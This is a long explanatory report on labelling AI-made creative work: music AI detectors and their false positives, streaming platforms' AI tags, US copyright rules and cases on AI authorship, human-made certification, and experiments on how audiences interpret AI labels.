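The traces are also fragile. *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？*, a 2026 article from the Chinese music-industry outlet Yinyue Xiansheng, describes a study published last year in the journal of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval. The dataset built for the study contains 10,000 human songs and 20,000 songs from the generators Suno and Udio. In one test, the commercial detector IRCAM Amplify classified 7 of 150 human songs as AI, a false positive rate of 4.7%. Resampling the audio, which changes the number of measurements per second in the file, made some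 correct results wrong. Detectors could also perform much worse on songs from generators that were poorly represented in their training data.

### What a rights holder can declare

Musicians usually reach streaming services through a distributor, a company that delivers their recordings along with information such as titles and credits. DDEX, short for Digital Data Exchange, sets the format for that information. In September 2025 it added fields for declaring AI use. The trade blog Interspace Music reports that rights holders can declare AI use separately for the vocals, instrumentation, composition and post-production, and that DDEX rejected a single AI-or-not checkbox. A guide from Dynamoi, a music promotion company, also lists lyrics.

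Spotify began showing AI credits in a test version in April 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits* explains that the rollout started with users of the distributor DistroKid, and that the credits appear in the Song Credits section of the mobile app. Disclosure is voluntary. According to Sound Credit, which sells software for crediting musicians, Spotify has said it will not rank songs lower because somebody disclosed how they were made.

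A song may lack AI credits because it was made without AI, because its maker did not disclose using it, or because its distributor does not yet support AI credits.

Houghton (2026), in *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap*, reports that SubmitHub analysed a million tracks and found that 38% featured AI, while 31% of creators denied it. This suggests that voluntary disclosure misses a lot of AI use. However, SubmitHub's own detector classified the tracks, so a musician who truthfully denied using AI but was wrongly flagged would look like a liar in these figures.

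### A song with an AI backing vocal

Suppose a musician writes a song, sings the lead and plays the guitar. She generates a backing vocal with an AI model and sends the finished mix to an automated mastering service, which uses AI to adjust the song's loudness and tone for release.

Under the DDEX scheme, she would declare AI vocals and AI post-production. Her Spotify credits would show that AI contributed to the vocals and production, but not whether it generated a few harmonies or the whole lead vocal. The credits also give the mastering as much prominence as the voice, although most listeners would probably care more about an AI-generated voice than about a loudness adjustment.

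Under Deezer's scheme, the song should get no tag because it is not fully AI-generated. Listeners would learn nothing about the backing vocal, and Deezer could still recommend the song. If the detector reacted to the synthetic voice and Deezer tagged the song, the tag would be a false positive by the company's own definition. The musician would have a weaker complaint than someone who had used no AI, because she would have to argue that her song was not "fully" AI-generated.

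The two schemes differ more sharply on other songs:

| How the song was made | AI use that the rights holder can declare | What Deezer's tag should show |
|---|---|---|
| Human song with an AI backing vocal and AI mastering | Vocals, post-production | No tag |
| Human lyrics, with a model composing, singing and playing | Vocals, instrumentation, composition | Probably AI-generated, because all the sound is synthetic |
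| AI-written words and tune, performed by a band | Lyrics, composition | No tag |
| Everything generated from a prompt | Vocals, instrumentation, composition, lyrics | AI-generated |

Even an accurate label for minor AI use can cause trouble. In September 2026 a music platform in China automatically marked a new song by the singer Huang Tingting as "AI-assisted creation", and listeners began to question it. Her studio replied that people had written and sung the song and that AI had only helped process the audio after the arrangement was finished. The label was defensible, but the word "creation" suggested a larger role for AI than the studio described.

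Li Xiaoying, a professor at the Communication University of China, has proposed a standard that combines the two approaches. As Yinyue Xiansheng describes it, each song would get one code (partly generated, fully generated or uncertain) and a record of AI use in the lyrics, singing, mixing, mastering and other stages. The musician's song would count as partly generated, and anyone could check the record to see why.

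### Deezer's figures and the fight against fraud

In November 2025 Deezer (2025) reported receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 34% of all deliveries. By June 2026 the number had risen to nearly 75,000, or more than 44%, according to Music Week's *Deezer launches online AI music detector covering 20 streaming platforms*. Deezer reported about 90,000 a day in July and nearly 90,000 in October, and said in July that AI tracks had peaked at more than half of deliveries in June. Judging by the November and first June figures, deliveries of all other music stayed at roughly 95,000 a day, so AI tracks accounted for almost all of the growth over that period.

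Few people listen to these tracks, which made up 1% to 3% of streams in Deezer's July figures. Deezer (2026) also says that up to 85% of the streams on AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and that it excluded those streams from its royalty calculations. Typically, a fraudster uploads tracks and has software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. Generators make this easier because they supply thousands of tracks cheaply, and the fraudster can spread the fake plays across them so that no single track attracts attention.

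Fraud helps to explain why Deezer's category covers only fully AI-generated tracks. Someone who wants to produce thousands of tracks quickly will not record lead vocals for each one, so the narrow category still covers this kind of mass production. It does not cover a musician's song that has an AI backing vocal.

The 85% figure is a share of streams, not of tracks or the people who upload them. Suppose Deezer has 1,000 AI tracks. If 990 of them get ten genuine plays each and the other ten get 5,610 fake plays each, 85% of the streams are fraudulent, but only 1% of the tracks have fake plays. Deezer would tag all 1,000 tracks and stop recommending them.

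Deezer removes fake streams from the royalty calculation whether or not a person made the track, so stopping fraudulent payments does not depend on the AI tag. Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations mainly affects plays by real people. Deezer says it does this because real artists should continue to be promoted, which is a judgment about who deserves an audience.

Other companies use different criteria. The streaming service TIDAL pays no royalties on recordings that it considers wholly AI-generated, even when real people listen to them. Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore, announced in April 2026 that it would block music made with unauthorised generative models, and using such a model for only part of a song can be enough to get it blocked. The policy depends mainly on whether the developer had permission for the model, rather than on how much of the song a person made. If the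 musician's backing vocal came from an unauthorised model, TuneCore might refuse her song before Deezer or Spotify received it.

### What untagged tracks could cost musicians

Many musicians fear that AI tracks will take a share of their royalties. MusicRadar's *Deezer to launch an AI sniffer for users on all platforms* quotes Deezer as aiming to ensure that such tracks "don't dilute the royalty pool in any significant way".

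Suppose, as a simplification, that a service divides €1 million equally among all streams, and AI tracks account for 2% of them. With no checks, the uploaders of those tracks would receive €20,000. If 85% of the AI tracks' streams are fraudulent and the service removes them, the uploaders receive about €3,000. On these figures, removing fake plays saves musicians far more than any decision about which tracks to tag.

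The 1% to 3% share does not make tags unnecessary. It comes from a service that already keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and it could be higher on a service that promotes them. It also leaves out any AI tracks the detector misses.

Fraud checks cannot help when listeners are real but mistaken about who made the music. 404 Media describes Qajar Jazz, an act whose music two volunteer-run detection projects classify as AI-generated. Many comments on its YouTube videos suggest that people believe they are hearing real musicians. 404 Media also mentions musicians who complain of competing with software that can produce thousands of tracks with no effort. An untagged track diverts money from musicians if the listener would have chosen a human band had she known, but it is harder to say that the money belonged to somebody else if she likes the track and doesn't care who made it.

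### The November 2026 reports of false positives

In early November, two publications warned that AI detectors were harming independent musicians. In *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, a Vice article, Boisvert (2026) names four tools with a record of false positives: SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud. She says electronic music, including tracks from the 1980s, is affected most, and calls the effect on independent music "catastrophic". She credits the findings to Digital Music News and gives no error rate or count of affected musicians. In *Human Enough?*, published by Digital Music News, King (2026) argues that even a score of "93% human" is an estimate that platforms can treat as a verdict.

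At least some of this evidence comes from a music PR agency, International Artist Marketing. Yinyue Xiansheng reports that the agency tested 23 songs by the German musician André Grafert, who records as Coloured Tears. The songs were covers of the Swedish electronic band Twice a Man, and Grafert said he had made them with ordinary digital tools and no generative AI. SubmitHub flagged all 23 as possibly AI-generated or AI-assisted, and spot checks with the other three tools gave similar results.

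The agency then tested the band's own recordings from 1982 to 1986. SubmitHub's detector flagged seven of them as possible AI when the agency submitted YouTube links, but classified all seven as human when it submitted them from Spotify. SubmitHub replied that low-quality audio from YouTube can cause mistakes, and that its percentage is the probability that AI was involved, not the share of the song that AI made.

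The seven old songs are the stronger evidence, because nobody had a music generator like Suno in 1986. They also show that the result can depend on which copy of a song somebody checks. The result for the covers depends on Grafert's word, but it has a plausible explanation. The distributor iMusician points out that detectors look for features such as perfectly regular rhythms and heavily processed vocals, which many people produce with ordinary software. In Release Magazine's *Twice a Man praise cover albums by Coloured Tears*, the original band says the new production feels "modern".

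These results don't give a false positive rate for music in general, because all the songs came from one part of electronic music. The companies involved also have interests in the outcome. The PR agency earns its money from musicians and benefits when their work looks genuine. The product it tested came from SubmitHub, which also sells promotion. TrackVerifier's maker offers a tool meant to change the verdict on a flagged song, so it may gain when songs are flagged.

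SubmitHub's own accuracy estimate is another reason for caution. In an older post about its *AI Song Checker*, the developer wrote that the tool was right about 90% of the time on the hundreds of songs he had tested. The company has since released new versions. Hypebot's *SubmitHub Will Give Up 10% of Its Revenue to Keep AI Music Out* (2026) reports that SubmitHub plans to bar tracks from its core promotion services if they score at least 85% likely to be AI-generated. SubmitHub expects to lose money as a result, which suggests that it is not flagging songs for profit. However, musicians whose songs are wrongly flagged would lose a way to find listeners.

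The four tools in these reports did not include Deezer's detector, so the reports do not show how often it makes mistakes. At Deezer's scale, even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 95 wrongly tagged tracks a day. Cyanite, which also sells music detection, calls false positives the technology's primary risk because they can lead to wrongful rejections and damage reputations.

### What happens after a wrong tag

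A mistake by a distributor can keep a song off every streaming service at once. In April 2026 the distributor TuneCore flagged a new record by the American metalcore band Zao for generative AI. Zao had used the company for more than ten years. The band wrote, "If we were using AI, it did its job poorly," and posted a video of its recording session. Heaven's Metal Magazine's *ZAO Flagged for Generative AI* (2026) describes drifting timing, breath noises and a visible distortion warning in the video.

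At first Zao could not reach anyone at TuneCore who could explain the decision, and considered releasing the record only on vinyl. TuneCore resolved the problem after the band's public complaint attracted attention.

TuneCore held back *So Many Roads*, an album by the Jamaican musician Papa Michigan, because one song showed signs of a generator trained on unauthorised data. Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026) reports that he posted a video of the studio and the musicians who played on the track. He also appealed and asked for a person to review the decision. He eventually removed the song so the rest of the album could come out on 14 August.

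Like Chinese platforms, distributors risk more by failing to catch AI work than by wrongly flagging human work. In September 2026, Universal Music Group sued DistroKid, alleging that it distributed infringing recordings and low-quality AI content. DistroKid denies the allegations. In *The AI Purge Has Begun*, Gouveia (2026) writes that real artists are losing their music in the industry's crackdown, but he starts from a friend's experience rather than a count of cases.

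A wrong tag on a streaming service first reduces a musician's reach, then her income. Deezer kept more than 42 million tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists over the past year. A musician whose song was among them by mistake could see the tag, but would struggle to prove how many listeners she had lost because of it. On TIDAL, a song wrongly classified as wholly AI-generated would earn nothing, no matter how many people played it. Grafert released his covers only on Bandcamp, which bans AI-generated music, so a mistake there could have removed them from sale altogether.

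A wrong tag could also recur on several services, because Deezer has licensed its detector to other companies since January 2026. *Understanding the 'Possibly AI' Badge*, from artist.tools, explains that the badge repeats classifications from the streaming services' metadata, without any analysis of the audio. A musician could therefore receive two tags that both come from the same mistake.

Deezer now scans playlists from rival services. Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer now lets listeners scan their own playlists for AI-generated tracks* notes that the free tool appears beside an invitation to move one's music library to Deezer. Spotify could therefore list AI vocals in a song's credits while Deezer's tool labels the same song "fully AI-generated". The law firm Venable (2026) argues that terms such as "AI-assisted" need to keep the same meaning from one company to the next, but shared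 definitions would not show which company had classified the song correctly.

The best evidence in an appeal is usually the project file and the stems, which are separate recordings of each voice and instrument, but even these may not be enough. A Chinese producer known as Haixianmian complained in September 2026 that QQ Music had marked his songs as AI, including one from 2016. He makes music with Vocaloid, software that synthesises singing from notes and lyrics and was in use long before today's generators. The platform asked for stems and then, for some songs, for further proof, although the 2016 song's date should have been stronger evidence than any stem.

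## How much human work counts in US copyright and human-made marks

To register a creative work, the U.S. Copyright Office has to decide which parts a person made, because American copyright protects only human authorship. Copyright begins as soon as somebody writes a work down or records it, but owners of American works generally have to apply for registration before they can sue over copying. The Office receives roughly half a million applications a year, so it depends heavily on what applicants tell it.

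### What applicants must declare

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They must also exclude from their claim any AI-generated content that is more than "de minimis" (too small to matter). Someone registering an illustrated story might claim the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, then enter "illustrations generated by artificial intelligence" under the heading for excluded material. Applicants should not list the model or its developer as an author. Those who are unsure how to fill in the form can state that the work contains AI material, and the Office will contact them.

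The guidance gives no percentage for "de minimis" but refers to an older rule that lets applicants use brief quotations and short phrases from existing works without disclaiming them. Under the guidance, edits made with Photoshop's AI features are analyzed like other AI output. PetaPixel's removal of the speck from a photograph of Istanbul would presumably be too small to disclaim, but the replacement of a dog with a kitten probably would not be, although the same tool made both edits.

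Applicants who don't disclose AI material risk losing the benefits of registration. The Office can cancel a registration that omitted essential information. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. People who registered a work before they understood the rule can correct the record with a supplementary registration.

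A disclaimer is an entry in a public register, so readers don't see it beside the work as they would an AI label. But it has larger consequences than most labels. An author who disclaims her illustrations cannot use copyright to stop a stranger from printing them on T-shirts.

### What the Office counts as authorship

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) explains how the Office decides which contributions count. It relies on the established principles that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, and that it requires originality, not effort. The Supreme Court has said that even a slight amount of creativity is enough, but that hours of work without any creativity are not.

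| What the person does | What copyright covers |
|---|---|
| Uses AI as an aid to her own expression | The work, as usual |
| Writes prompts and accepts the result | Nothing in the output, given current tools |
| Gives the model her own drawing, text or recording | Whatever remains perceptible in the output |
| Selects and arranges AI material creatively | The selection and arrangement, but not the material |
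| Modifies AI output | The modifications, if they are original enough |

The first category includes a song by the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke. Another singer recorded the song, and an AI model trained on Travis's old recordings converted the performance into his voice while keeping the other singer's phrasing. The Office registered the recording because it considered the model a tool for producing what the human team wanted. A DDEX credit for AI vocals would still be accurate, because the credit does not depend on whose expression is in the vocals.

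For *Rose Enigma*, the artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masklike face with roses and had an AI model turn the drawing into a realistic picture. The US Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing that viewers could still see, such as the outline of the mask and the position of the leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed the realistic lighting and the three-dimensional nose and lips. For *Suryast*, the applicant supplied his own photograph and asked software to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the image because it did not clearly show what he had contributed.

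By the same reasoning, the nurse in Porto would probably keep the copyright in the parts of her Portuguese article that a reader could still recognise in the English version, including its examples and the order of its argument. It is less clear whether copyright would cover the model's own word choices. Amazon's rules would require her to declare the whole translation as AI-generated. The man who wrote his own sentences from a chatbot's outline would not have to declare them to Amazon as AI-generated, and he would keep the copyright in them, because the Office does not think that brainstorming or outlining with AI affects the copyright in what a person then writes.

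### Why prompts are not enough

The Office compares someone who writes prompts to someone who commissions an artist. In a 1989 case about a sculpture, the Supreme Court held that the sculptor was an author. An appeals court had already said that the charity that conceived the sculpture did not become an author just by giving detailed suggestions and directions. But in a case about maps, a man who directed a printer in specific detail counted as the author because the printer had only carried out his design. The difference is whether the person or machine doing the work still has creative choices to make.

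The Office tested this by giving Google's Gemini a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified the weather, the lighting and "highly detailed wood". The picture included the cat and the pipe but no wood. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, the cat looked very different.

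Newer models may follow such a prompt more closely, which would weaken part of the example. But the prompt did not mention the cat's breed or expression, so even a model that followed it perfectly would have had to supply them.

Several commenters on the Office's inquiry disagreed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person should be considered the author of an output if her instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect her original conception. A publishers' association compared repeated prompting to a painter adding dabs of paint until the canvas matches what she has in mind. The Office replied that revising a prompt is like rolling the dice again, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the model makes them.

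The Office also rejected "authorship by adoption", the theory that people become authors by recognising a result as what they wanted. It cited the law professor Daniel Gervais, who imagined going into a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset. Finding one would not make him the painter. The comparison is a little unfair to people who revise their prompts, because their revisions produce new images. They are more like a client who keeps sending back an illustrator's drafts. But under the commissioning cases, the client is not the author either, unless the client's instructions leave the illustrator nothing creative to decide.

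### Three registration decisions

In September 2022 Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. According to *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Kashtanova wrote the text, generated the pictures with Midjourney, then cropped them and arranged them into panels. The application did not make this clear. The Copyright Office learned how the book was made from Kashtanova's public statements and began to cancel the registration in October. The Center for Art Law's *Copyright Registration for AI Generated Works* reports that Kashtanova argued that using Midjourney was like using a camera or Photoshop.

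In February 2023 the US Copyright Office decided that Kashtanova's copyright covered the text and the selection and arrangement of words and images, but not the images themselves. If the decision is right, a rival who reproduced whole pages would infringe it, but one who copied only a single picture of the heroine would not.

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. Allen had used at least 624 prompts in Midjourney, according to *Copyright Office denies Jason Allen was author of Théâtre D'opéra image* (2023), a post on the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. He then removed flaws and added new visual content in Photoshop, and used another AI program to enlarge the image. The IP Law Blog reports that he did not mention AI in his September 2022 copyright application, but the examiner knew about the prize and asked about his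 use of AI.

The US Copyright Office told Allen to disclaim the parts that Midjourney had made. He declined, so the Office refused to register the work. Its Review Board upheld the refusal in September 2023 but, as Mondaq reports, left him free to apply again with a disclaimer. The Office would then consider whether his own changes were original enough for copyright.

Kent Keirsey, who heads the AI image company Invoke, took a different approach with *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture of a face that resembles stained glass. He began with a generated image and used inpainting to replace selected areas. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports about 35 of these edits. For each, Keirsey decided which area to change and chose among the results. Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, notes that the changes took only ten minutes and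 that some people might see little difference between the first image and the last.

The Office refused Keirsey's application in August 2024, then registered the work on 30 January 2025, the day after it published its report. In its letter, quoted by Harvard Law School, the Office found enough human authorship "in the selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material". Invoke had claimed only that arrangement, not the generated pieces. It made the picture partly to show that work made with its product could qualify for copyright, so it had a commercial reason to ask for something the Office could grant.

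Keirsey's 35 edits in ten minutes earned a registration and Allen's 624 prompts did not, partly because the two men claimed different things. Keirsey claimed an arrangement, while Allen claimed the whole picture. The Office has never decided whether Allen's Photoshop work would qualify by itself. Effort also doesn't count toward copyright, so the number of prompts was irrelevant.

The question remains why inpainting should count when prompting does not. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI generated image received copyright registration based on selection coordination and arrangement* (2025) calls this an artificial distinction and argues that the test should be whether someone made a minimally creative selection or arrangement "through whatever means". The objection has some force, since Keirsey also relied on the model to fill each area and then picked a result he liked. But he also made a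 series of decisions about where things went. A prompt usually leaves most of those decisions to the model, but if a long prompt fixed the position of 35 objects and the model followed it, the process would be hard to distinguish from his.

The registration also protects less than the headlines suggested. Copying the whole face would probably infringe the copyright, but copying one generated eye would not. The Office generally refuses to register an arrangement of only two or three elements, so a person who generates a portrait and replaces just the hat would probably get no protection for the arrangement.

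### Thaler and Allen in court

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, wanted copyright for a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made by itself. The US Copyright Office refused his 2018 application. A federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did an appeals court in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

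The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case ended Thaler's claim but settled little for other artists. It does not mean the Court agreed with the lower courts. The question Thaler put to the Court, reproduced in Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, concerned works made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". Hardly anyone who uses an image generator professionally would describe their own work that way.

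Allen's case is therefore more important for people who write prompts. He sued the Office in September 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *Artist Sues for Copyright Protection After Using 624 AI Prompts* (2024) reports that he said he had chosen the picture's colours, style and era. Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* records that he asked the court in August 2025 to decide in his favour without a trial. The government made the opposite request. Its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office's *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026), argues that Midjourney's picture cannot have copyright and that Allen only "modestly revised" it. The case still appears to be undecided. Courts do not have to accept the Office's view of prompts, and a ruling for Allen could change the treatment of many works that people have already disclaimed.

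### The comparison with photography

Kashtanova's comparison with a camera has a long history. In 1884 a company that had copied a photograph of Oscar Wilde told the Supreme Court that photographs could not be copyrighted because a machine made them. The Court rejected this argument because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had designed the scene by posing Wilde, choosing the costume and draperies, and drawing out the expression he wanted.

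Many photographers control much less than Sarony did. A tourist who photographs a busy square does not choose where anyone stands, and her phone may set the focus and exposure and merge several frames. A wildlife photographer may be asleep when a camera left in a forest photographs a passing fox. If both can hold copyright in their pictures, it seems unfair to deny it to somebody who spent weeks refining prompts. Some commenters to the Copyright Office made a similar argument about Jackson Pollock, who did not know exactly where his paint would land.

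The U.S. Copyright Office says authorship depends on how much a person controls the work, not on whether they can predict the result. For example, Jackson Pollock chose the colours, number of layers and texture of his paintings, and physically carried out those choices himself. A wildlife photographer chooses the camera's location, angle, speed and exposure, and so decides how the picture will frame a fox even if the fox appears by chance.

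This answer works well for the fox but less well for the tourist, who may have decided only where to point her phone. Still, if she takes two steps to the left, her new position determines how the picture changes. When Allen changes one word of his prompt, by contrast, the model may also move the windows, redraw the costumes and alter the light, none of which he decided.

The Office is less persuasive when it argues that users lack control because one prompt can produce many pictures. Midjourney lets users set a "seed", a starting number that makes the same prompt produce nearly the same picture each time. By the Office's argument, setting a seed should strengthen a user's claim to copyright, but it only lets her reproduce the picture. The better reason for refusing her copyright is that she did not choose the details the model filled in.

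Control also comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image made with Stable Diffusion. The user had chosen more than 150 prompts and made further adjustments, and the court thought the picture reflected his personal expression. Allen might well have won in that court. Japan's guidelines list the number of attempts as a relevant factor, while the US Copyright Office considers it irrelevant. British law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats the person who made the arrangements needed to create them as their author.

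The Office also gives policy reasons for its position. It sees little need to encourage AI companies further, and it fears that a flood of generated work could leave human authors unable to earn a living, which it thinks would make society poorer. This value judgment is openly stated and reasonable, but the rule may not always help the people it is meant to protect. A publisher may prefer a generated picture to an illustrator's work because nobody owns the picture and the publisher can use it without paying anyone. However, competitors can also reuse the picture, so companies that want exclusive rights have a reason to hire an illustrator.

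### The Authors Guild's certificate

A copyright disclaimer identifies the AI-generated part of a work, whereas a human-made mark lets people advertise their own part. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, told the Copyright Office that repeated prompting was like spinning a roulette wheel. It launched a "Human Authored" certificate in the same month as the Office's report. An author can put the logo on a book if a person wrote the text, even if they made minor use of AI, such as to check spelling and grammar.

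The certificate relies on the author's word. She registers the book online and signs an agreement to use the logo, which is a trademark. Readers can look the book up in a public database. At launch, the scheme was open only to Guild members with single-author books, so its main cost was membership. Because the scheme doesn't use a detector, an honest author can't be rejected for her style, but an author can also obtain the logo by lying. If somebody finds out, the Guild can act against her under trademark law and the agreement.

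The certificate concerns the words, so it would not suit the nurse's English article, even though every claim in it is hers. The man who borrowed a chatbot's outline has a better case for it. This would seem sensible to readers who mainly want to know who wrote the sentences, but those who care more about whose ideas they are reading could reasonably think the logo belongs on the nurse's article instead.

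### Substack and ArtStation

McCoubrey's *Enter, the age of provenance* describes a feature on the newsletter platform Substack called "Scan for AI text", which uses the detector Pangram to estimate how much of an eligible piece is human-written or AI-assisted. Writers can also add a statement headed "How I make this" to explain their use of AI. Substack says it objects to passing off AI writing as a person's, not to AI itself.

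The statement can describe things the scan cannot detect. The nurse could write that she had dictated the article in Portuguese and used a model to translate it, which would explain a high AI score to readers. The man with the borrowed outline would probably get a low score, and readers would learn about the chatbot only if he told them. McCoubrey, who runs a content agency, thinks the important distinction is between AI that presents a person's thinking and AI that supplies an opinion the person never formed. No score measures that distinction, so Substack has to rely on the writer's honesty for what may be the most important fact.

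Combining the scan with an optional statement also puts some pressure on writers to explain themselves. A writer who uses no AI may not want to describe her methods, but if the scan wrongly flags her work, leaving the statement blank may look like an admission that she used AI. Even with a detector as accurate as Pangram, a platform with many writers will have some in this position.

ArtStation, where artists for games and films show their portfolios, has a longer history of conflict over AI. In December 2022 artists filled the site with "No AI" images to protest against generated work. In *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, Foley (2026) reported a new policy in September 2026. ArtStation is acting against AI art itself rather than against pretence, which is Substack's concern.

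That difference affects people who are honest about using AI. A writer who discloses heavy use of a model on Substack has met the platform's stated objection, but disclosure does not satisfy a site that objects to AI art itself, and may draw the site's attention to the work. Such a site also has to decide what counts as AI art. An illustrator might generate ten rough compositions, choose one and spend forty hours painting over it. The Copyright Office could register her painting and exclude whatever remained of the generated sketch, but a portfolio site must either show the picture or act against it.

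### Human washing

TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art*, published on 4 December 2026, describes customers who generate an image with AI and then pay an artist to remake it by hand. One company, Art & See, helps people turn ChatGPT images into paintings on canvas. Some customers already like the AI version but still want a human to have helped make it.

The article connects this with "human washing", a term for brands profiting from the appeal of human craft, sometimes while hiding their own use of AI. A customer who commissions a canvas for her living room deceives nobody, and the artist gets paid. But a gallery would deceive buyers if it sold the same canvas as "100% human-made" and let them assume the painter invented the scene.

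The label "painted by hand" would be true of that canvas because a person held the brush. But it doesn't show who designed the composition, which may be what a buyer is paying for. A detector would be little help, since the paint carries none of the traces that a generator leaves in a file. Similarly, somebody could copy out a chatbot's story with a pen. The manuscript would be handwritten, but it would not meet a rule that a person must have written the text.

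Copyright law handles the painting better because protection depends on where each part came from. In 1951 an American court protected engravings copied from old paintings because they differed enough from the originals. It added that even differences caused by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder could count. The artist who copies an AI image might therefore own whatever his version adds, such as distinctive brushwork. He would not own the composition, and neither would the customer if she had only written a prompt. If his copy is very faithful, no part of it may be protected.

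Moruzzi, Tallyn and colleagues (2025), in *Content Authenticities*, suggest why one mark cannot serve every buyer. After a workshop with 34 experts from across the creative industries, they concluded that people want different kinds of authenticity in different contexts. A record of a work's origins might need to show who deserves credit and what the maker intended, as well as whether AI was involved. For the canvas, a short label such as "Painted by hand from an AI-generated design" would cover most of this. The seller might lose some customers by using it, which would be a good indication that the use of AI in the design mattered to them.

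### Who has to prove human work

Copyright applicants bear the initial burden of proof, but most meet it simply by describing what they contributed. The Office asked more of Allen because his prize was famous, and of Kashtanova because of posts about how the comic was made. An unknown artist who didn't mention Midjourney might have received a full registration without any questions, so the rule works best against applicants who are honest or well known.

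If the owner registered the work before publication or within five years afterwards, a court treats the Copyright Office's certificate as initial evidence that the copyright is valid. A person accused of copying then has to produce evidence that it isn't, which is difficult when the only records of how the owner made the work are on the owner's computer.

Keirsey had to do more because the Office had already refused him. Lamansky reports in *AI Generated Art Copyright Office Weighs In Again* that Keirsey sent the Office a time-lapse video of the work being made. Invoke's software made the process easy to record, and his company had planned the application as a demonstration. An illustrator who worked the same way but saved only the finished picture would have had much less evidence to send.

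The Authors Guild accepts a signed promise, so anyone who doubts a certified book has to find the evidence. On Substack, a reader can run a scan in moments, and the writer then has to explain the result. A video would help a writer or painter in either case if it showed the creative decisions being made. Keirsey's recording showed which decisions he made and which he left to the model. A film of an artist copying a ChatGPT image onto canvas could show every brushstroke but not how the design was made.

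## Experiments on how people read the labels

A gallery can accurately label a hand-painted copy of an AI image and still misjudge how buyers will interpret the label. Researchers study how people interpret labels by showing them the same post, article or picture with different labels, or with none. They assign the versions at random, so a clear difference between the groups' answers is probably due to the label. Most of these experiments are online surveys whose participants are paid to look at posts and answer questions about them. On a real social media feed, people usually look at a post for a few seconds and may never notice its label.

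### Words for AI and words for deception

Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked people in countries including the United States, Mexico and Brazil which terms they would apply to different kinds of content. MIT Sloan reports that people connected "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had produced it. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" therefore made people think more of the method and less of deceit. These results suggest that "Manipulated with AI", a label the EU's drafters once suggested, would have sounded less accusatory than "manipulated" alone.

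*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) used two experiments on 7,579 Americans in late 2023 to test whether labels change what people believe. Each person saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Participants rated how likely they were to share or respond to the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

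In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person who saw the "AI-generated" label was more sceptical than about 56% of those who saw no label. For "Manipulated", the figure was about 61%. A label saying that fact-checkers had found the post false lowered belief by 0.23 standard deviations, but the difference between that and "AI-generated" could have been due to chance.

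The second experiment distinguished process labels from warnings about harm, which the MIT policy paper called impact labels. A label stating both that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Wittenberg and colleagues found no sign that either message strengthened the other's effect.

The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment, which may suit a platform that only wants to explain how an image was made. But the label also made people doubt the post's claim, so it worked partly as a warning even though its wording did not mention accuracy.

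All the images were misleading, so the experiments could not show what happens when a label appears on an image that is not. They also measured what people said they would do after seeing a single post. Even with only one post to look at, some participants said they had missed the label at first.

The Dais' *Human or AI* describes a Canadian experiment that used a mock Facebook feed, which resembles ordinary use. It reports that small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, and that full-screen labels had the largest effect. Meta's "AI info" is a small label. A platform that wanted its labels to change behaviour would have to interrupt people, which would be hard to justify for a photograph edited only to remove a speck.

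### What readers think "AI-generated" means

In experiments on 4,034 Americans, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) found that people rated news headlines as less accurate when they believed AI had written them. But the researchers described the AI as fully autonomous, whereas platforms rarely explain their labels.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) did not explain the label to participants. They showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true. For each story, participants saw either a human-written headline or one that ChatGPT had written from the same article. Half of the participants rated the headlines' accuracy and the other half rated their willingness to share them, both on a scale from 1 to 6.

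Labelling the ChatGPT headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.17 points on average. The same label lowered ratings of human-written headlines by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison. It lowered ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount. A "False" label lowered ratings by 0.56 points, so people did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false".

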